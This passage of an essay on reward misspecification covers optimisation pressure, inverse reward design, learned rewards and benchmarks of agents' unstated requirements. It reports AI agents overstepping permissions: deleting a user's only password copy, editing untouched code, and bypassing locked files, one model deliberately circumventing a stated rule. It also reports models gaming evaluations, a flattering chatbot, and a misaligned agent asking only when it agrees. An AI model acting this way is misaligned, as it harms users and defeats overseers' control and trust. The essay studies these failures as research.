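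The bound covers all the information in the specified reward, wherever it came from. If a designer builds a reward model from a language model, much of that information comes from the human text the language model was trained on, so the designer doesn't have to write it down.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) offers some evidence of how much this can save. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance. Given a pretrained model, programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. After the further training that developers usually add, less than one kilobyte could be enough. The programs could be this short because the model already contained most of what it needed.

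A reward model with 10 billion parameters also has plenty of room for the information, at least at the milder end of the table. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 20 gigabytes, which is 40,000 times half a megabyte. But it is too small for the bound of 550 gigabytes, and much of what it stores has nothing to do with values.

Good performance on typical tasks also doesn't guarantee that the option an agent values most is safe. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that sets two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains crash, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will cause the crash. With thirty switches there are 1.07 billion settings, and one such error would be enough to cause a crash. A test that samples settings at random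 would almost certainly miss it.

To do this much harm, however, the error has to be in exactly the wrong place. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be well aligned, though they don't estimate how often training would produce a catastrophic one. Pretraining should make the crudest errors less likely, since a model that has read about train crashes is unlikely to rate one highly. It protects less in situations that human writing hardly covers, and an agent that searches widely for reward may end up in those situations.

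### Optimising less

A reward that is unsafe to maximise can still be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a mixture of policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. It then chooses a new mixture that maximises

λ × (average specified reward) − (distance from the starting mixture),

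where the distance is again a KL divergence and λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can provide, there is some specified reward and some λ for which the agent does better than the starting mixture. The only condition is that the starting policies may differ in how good they really are.

Suppose the box-carrying robot has 1,000 possible routes, all equally likely at first. Of these, 900 are ordinary routes with a specified reward of 0 and a true value of 0.5. Another 99 are quick and clear, with a specified reward of 1 and a true value of 0.9. The last route cuts through the showroom and has a specified reward of 2 and a true value of −1. Under the formula, the probability of each route is proportional to e^(λ × specified reward).

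| Pressure λ | Chance of the showroom route | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 12.3% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 58.6% | −0.22 |
| 10 | 99.6% | −0.99 |

Moderate pressure helps because good routes far outnumber disastrous ones, but strong pressure picks out the single route with the highest reward. The designer can't work out from the theorem where to stop, and in this example would need to know about the showroom to find the best λ. Developers use rough versions of the same idea when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version, or stop training early. These limits also restrict how much good the system can do.

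Neth suggests optimising until things get worse, then stopping and looking for a better reward. People would need to notice whether their situation was improving and be able to switch the agent off, but they wouldn't have to measure everything they value. In the table, though, the average true value is close to its peak at λ = 2, so a designer who watched only the average would see nothing wrong, even though a trip through the showroom is already 32 times as likely as at the start.

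A reward needs less detail when the agent makes only small changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that never wastes resources, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. If the reward covers the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, any sufficiently small change that increases the reward also makes people better off. In the first example, once x has reached 8 and y is still 2, another unit of y is worth much more than another unit of x, so a reward for y alone would be right for a while.

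### Harmless omissions

Some omissions do no harm even under full optimisation, because they don't change which behaviour scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training, and identifies the most familiar harmful error as rewarding a bad answer more than the best one. If the best answer earns 1 and a worthless one mistakenly earns 0.6, the best answer still scores highest. But the mistake can slow training. If the model initially earns 0.3 on average and gives the worthless answer more often than the best one, it may first learn to give the worthless answer and keep giving mostly that answer for a long time.

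Omissions that do change behaviour often have modest effects too. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a large model trained with a flawed reward rarely fails at its task completely. More often it learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted. This is far from catastrophic, but developers can easily miss it because they look at the evaluation.

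Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they know about it. They worry that a very capable agent has too many ways to fail for anyone to list in advance. But a designer only has to rule out the failures that a given agent can cause and would earn reward for. A robot that carries boxes along a locked corridor can do little damage even if its reward covers only boxes, while an agent that maintains the electricity grid could cause a blackout because its reward left out one safety threshold.

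## Can an agent supply what the reward function leaves out?

Suppose the designer hires a person to move the boxes at a fixed rate per box, and the written agreement doesn't mention vases. If there is a vase on her route, she will walk around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the written agreement is only part of her contract, and that law and custom supply the rest as implied terms. One of those terms is a penalty for breaking the vase. Her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she will probably feel ashamed.

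Implied terms also protect the worker. She has to avoid breakages, but she doesn't have to finish the job after her employer has locked her out. Both sides know this when they sign, so they can safely leave the agreement incomplete. Many of the terms the law supplies are default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. A contract for clearing out a condemned building, for instance, could state that breakages don't matter.

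### Learning what people will object to

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need similar support from outside the reward function. They want an agent that can predict how the people around it would judge an action, whatever their norms are, and that counts their disapproval against the action. They think writing a community's norms into the agent would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary from group to group and depend heavily on context.

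One simple way to write such a reward is

R(s, a) − k × P(people here would condemn action a in state s),

where k sets how much condemnation counts. In the earlier example, driving through the vase gained the robot 60 points an hour. Suppose k is 500. In an ordinary office, the chance that people would condemn breaking the vase might be 90%, so the expected cost is 450 points and the robot takes the detour. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, the chance might fall to 10%. The cost is then 50 points, and the robot drives through. Nobody had to write a rule about emergencies, but the designer still had to choose k, and the robot needed good estimates of what people would condemn.

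Those estimates concern a group, so learning one person's preferences isn't enough. A worker who dislikes the vase will still walk around it if she expects others to object.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested in *Reading the Room* (2026) whether language models can learn a group's norms from experience. A newcomer joined a group of AI agents debating difficult exam questions, and it could see their reasoning only if it followed a rule it had not been told. The rules were arbitrary, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". When the newcomer broke the rule, the other agents replied only "No response."

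Newcomers that had a record of their last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a leading model. Adding a component that edited their messages to fit the group's norms helped considerably, but the results varied with the type of rule and the model. The agents also copied habits that the group did not enforce. In one case, the rule required a particular symbol, but the agent concluded that it also had to use a second symbol and two words that the others happened to use. This copying continued even when the researchers penalised it.

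Wynn and colleagues invented the rules so that no model could have learned them from its training data. Their results therefore have little bearing on vases, which are covered extensively in the text language models are trained on. They are more relevant to a workplace with an unwritten local custom.

### Treating the reward as evidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the specified reward is the agent's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent instead treat it as evidence about the reward the designer intended. Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind, but not necessarily in others.

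Let r* be the intended reward, r̂ the specified reward and M the environment the designer had in mind. The probability that the designer writes r̂ is then

P(r̂ | r*, M) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average intended reward that a robot would earn in M by pursuing r̂. The number β represents the designer's skill. If it is zero, the designer picks a reward at random, and if it is very large, the designer almost always picks the best one available. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

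P(r* | r̂, M) ∝ P(r̂ | r*, M) × P(r*),

where P(r*) is what the robot believed before it saw the specified reward.

Suppose the designer either cares about the vase, at 500 points, or doesn't care about it at all. The designer can write a reward for boxes only or one that also penalises breaking the vase. With the numbers used earlier, an hour's work is worth the following to the designer:

| Designer's values | Specified reward | Empty room | Room with a vase |
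|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the vase | Boxes only | 360 | −140 |
| Cares about the vase | Boxes and vase penalty | 360 | 300 |
| Doesn't care | Boxes only | 360 | 360 |
| Doesn't care | Boxes and vase penalty | 360 | 300 |

Suppose the robot receives the reward for boxes only. If the designer was thinking of an empty room, the two rewards would have worked equally well, so the robot learns nothing about vases from the choice. If it started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the designer cared about vases, it should still think so. But if the designer was thinking of a room with a vase, leaving out the penalty is strong evidence that the designer doesn't care. With β at 0.01, a designer who cared would leave it out only 1.2% of the time, and one who didn't care would leave it out 65% of the time. The robot's estimate of the chance that the designer cares should therefore fall from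 50% to 1.8%.

Knowing where the designer tested the reward can help the robot tell an oversight from a deliberate choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation. If someone tells you that some of the apples are red, you normally conclude that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". You wouldn't conclude this if you knew the speaker had seen only half the apples.

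The calculation is hard in realistic cases because, to compare the specified reward with the alternatives, the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every other reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first considers only a sample of the possible rewards. In the second, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the specified reward, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

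The robot must also decide how to handle its remaining uncertainty. If it maximises the average reward, it behaves as if it were certain of that average. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the vase being worth 500 points. The average loss is 50 points, which is less than the 60 points it gains by driving straight through, so it breaks the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample plausible reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, so it takes the detour.

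### Lava in the test

In the experiment, a simulated robot crossed a grid to reach a target. The designer knew about dirt, grass and targets, and the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test map, 5% of the squares were lava, which the designer had never considered. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava.

In the easier versions, the robot's sensors had a separate signal for lava, or two sensors that had agreed during training gave conflicting readings. A robot that took its reward literally could drive into the lava because its reward did not discourage this. Robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided these failures.

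The harder versions had no lava signal. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and lava produced a different pattern from the other terrains. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, inverse reward design worked about as well as in the easier versions. It did worse when the designer first trained a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The program had to give lava one of those three labels, sometimes "target", and this removed most of the evidence that lava was something new.

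The method can therefore help with things nobody thought of, if they show up in the robot's data. The experiment used small grids, simulated designers, and rewards that were simple weighted sums. The method also must start with a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the right one.

A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. If an office gets a new carpet, the robot may always drive around it and move 300 boxes an hour when it could move 360. The researchers expect the robot will need to ask the designer about unfamiliar things, but they did not test this.

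### Rewards learned from people's choices

A designer can also have a model learn the reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. The developer fits the model so that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the score that the model gives each answer. If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. Stanczak and colleagues observe that the resulting reward reflects people's values only in the scenarios that designers or annotators supplied.

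The usual check is how well the model scores examples it has not seen before. Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a low enough average error on such a test guarantees good behaviour after training. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic datasets for which training can still produce very bad behaviour.

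The robot's routes show how both results can be true. Suppose a model scores every route correctly except the one through the showroom, which it scores at 1 although its true value is −1. If one trip in 10,000 in the test data goes through the showroom, the average error is only 0.0002. But the best other route is worth 0.9, so an agent that maximises the learned reward will go through the showroom every time, and each trip will be worth 1.9 less than if it had taken that other route.

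The model makes that mistake only if it overrates the showroom by at least 1.9 points, so an average error below 0.00019 would rule the mistake out. If only one trip in a million went through the showroom, the average error would have to be below 0.0000019. A designer who doesn't know how rare the dangerous cases are can't tell how low the average error needs to be.

The problem arises because training changes which cases the agent encounters. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain even when developers penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. Learned rewards save the designer from listing every circumstance, but somebody still has to collect examples of the ones that matter.

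### Asking after release

The designer can keep supplying information after the agent is in use. Marklund and colleagues list three ways this helps: the designer can correct the agent after seeing what it does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn what people want from its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

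An agent that asks the designer what is safe could avoid the need for most of the 4 million bits that a reward fixed in advance required in the simplified case. If the agent first discovers which group of outcomes is attainable and then asks, the designer only has to identify one safe outcome in that group. This takes about 10 bits if one outcome in a thousand is safe.

Ten bits is a short message, but the designer might have to examine about a thousand options to find a safe one. The agent must also ask before it acts and describe the options accurately. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that an advanced agent's willingness to ask could show how well its goals match the designer's, since a badly aligned agent loses more by being corrected. They add that counting questions would not be enough, because such an agent could ask only when it already agreed with the designer and otherwise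 act without asking.

### What language models already know

The strongest objection to this argument is that a modern agent starts with some knowledge of what people care about. A language model was trained on many descriptions of people upset about broken things, so a designer doesn't need to tell it that vases matter. In inverse reward design terms, it begins with a good estimate of P(r*), the prior over the true reward function.

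In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that values shared by almost everyone in a society can't be very complicated, since children learn them within a few years. They concluded that AI systems should learn these values early.

If they are right, unforeseen circumstances should matter much less for language models than for the box-carrying robot. But an agent also has to act on what it knows. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal, the agent must first predict what people will condemn and then count it as a loss. A model could have an excellent estimate of P while k is close to zero, so that it predicts condemnation well but gives it almost no weight. Training a model to predict human writing teaches it what people object to, but later training on rewards can still favour that behaviour, as happened with OpenAI's flattering chatbot.

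In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, then wrote prompts that included some and left out others. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as that a travel adviser mention visas if the trip crosses a border. These conditional requirements are the most similar to what a reward function leaves out, and the models filled them in least often.

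Unstated requirements were also less stable. When developers replaced one version of a model with another, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who relies on a model's background knowledge may therefore lose part of it in the next update without warning.

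Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because models followed each one less reliably as Yang and colleagues added more to the prompt, and performance fell by as much as 19%. Choosing which requirements to state, and leaving out those the model already met, worked better. Developers don't seem to choose well, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts even when the prompt left them out. All of these models are now old, and later ones follow long instructions better.

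### Unstated requirements in agents' tasks

Agents can inspect their environment before they act, which should make it easier to discover what a user wants. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simple requests on a simulated phone. Each request had unstated requirements that the agent could discover. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's earbuds, one each, to listen to a podcast. The agent should notice that the audio balance is set heavily to one side and that each person would hear only one stereo channel.

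The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios and met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. Agents often failed because they acted without checking the calendar, the settings or the backups. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5% of the scenarios while GPT-5 passed 44.9%.

These figures exaggerate how often agents fail at ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model had failed it. They also didn't let agents ask questions, as a sensible assistant often would.

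*EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, helps distinguish failures to find information from failures to use it. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements stated in a shopper's request, but only 69.8% of those in the shopper's profile and 70.9% of those it could learn by asking. Almost every model had read the profile, so most of the difficulty lay in applying its contents. Across seven models, average accuracy was 51.8% when a request had at most one implicit requirement and 27.2% when it had three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not cause this drop.

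### Doing more than the user asked

An agent may also overstep in ways that the user never thought to forbid. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using 500 harmless tasks for programming agents. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

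Each task came in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code exceeded its permission in 17.1% of the paired tasks when the statement was missing, and never when it was included. The model had the same background knowledge in both versions, so that knowledge alone was not enough to keep it within bounds.

The software around the model mattered even more. Three of the products let agents carry on without asking, and their agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. The researchers chose tasks to separate careful agents from careless ones, so ordinary work should produce lower rates.

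*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also found that programming agents changed code they had not been asked to touch in up to 59.33% of cases. In system tasks, up to 79% of runs left behind unrequested test or draft files. An extra draft file is usually a minor nuisance, so the higher figure is less alarming than it sounds.

More recent models still do this. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real programming sessions and had another model play the user from some point onwards. In one scenario, the user only asked questions, such as why the code was slow. The three models tested took unrequested actions in 6 to 31 of the 100 sessions. Overall, though, their overreach was mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, they averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven sessions in ten scored the minimum.

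Another scenario tests more directly whether agents act on what they know. The agent needed to change a locked file. With no instruction about locked files, each of the three models got around the lock in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. This is hard to interpret, because an agent might reasonably take the lock for a fault. Lim and Neo then added a written rule against changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule, but Kimi K3 broke it in 13 sessions. In at least one of them, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

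Those 13 sessions are good evidence that a model can identify what its user wants and still do something else. The results for the other two models are more hopeful, because a single sentence was enough to correct them. Without it, they had evidently either not worked out the user's wishes or given them too little weight. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving wider permission than anyone intended.

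### Judgement, rules and permission

If models can fill some gaps, a developer has to decide how far to rely on them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules. It reasons that rules often don't cover every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly, whereas judgement can adapt to new situations. It also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

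Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. It therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be very serious.

The experiments suggest that some rules can cover circumstances nobody foresaw. The permission statement in Qu and colleagues' tasks said what the job allowed, so its author didn't have to think of everything an agent might damage. Under a rule like this, the agent has to leave alone anything the author overlooked, or ask about it, whereas an omission usually leaves the agent free to act.

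Permission rules can make an agent too cautious, like the robot that avoids every unfamiliar square. An agent that asks before every step saves its user little work, and a user who gets fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Permission rules are most useful when the permitted actions are easy to describe, as they are for tidying a folder. They are much harder to apply to an agent that maintains a company's software, because nobody can say in advance which files the next repair will involve.
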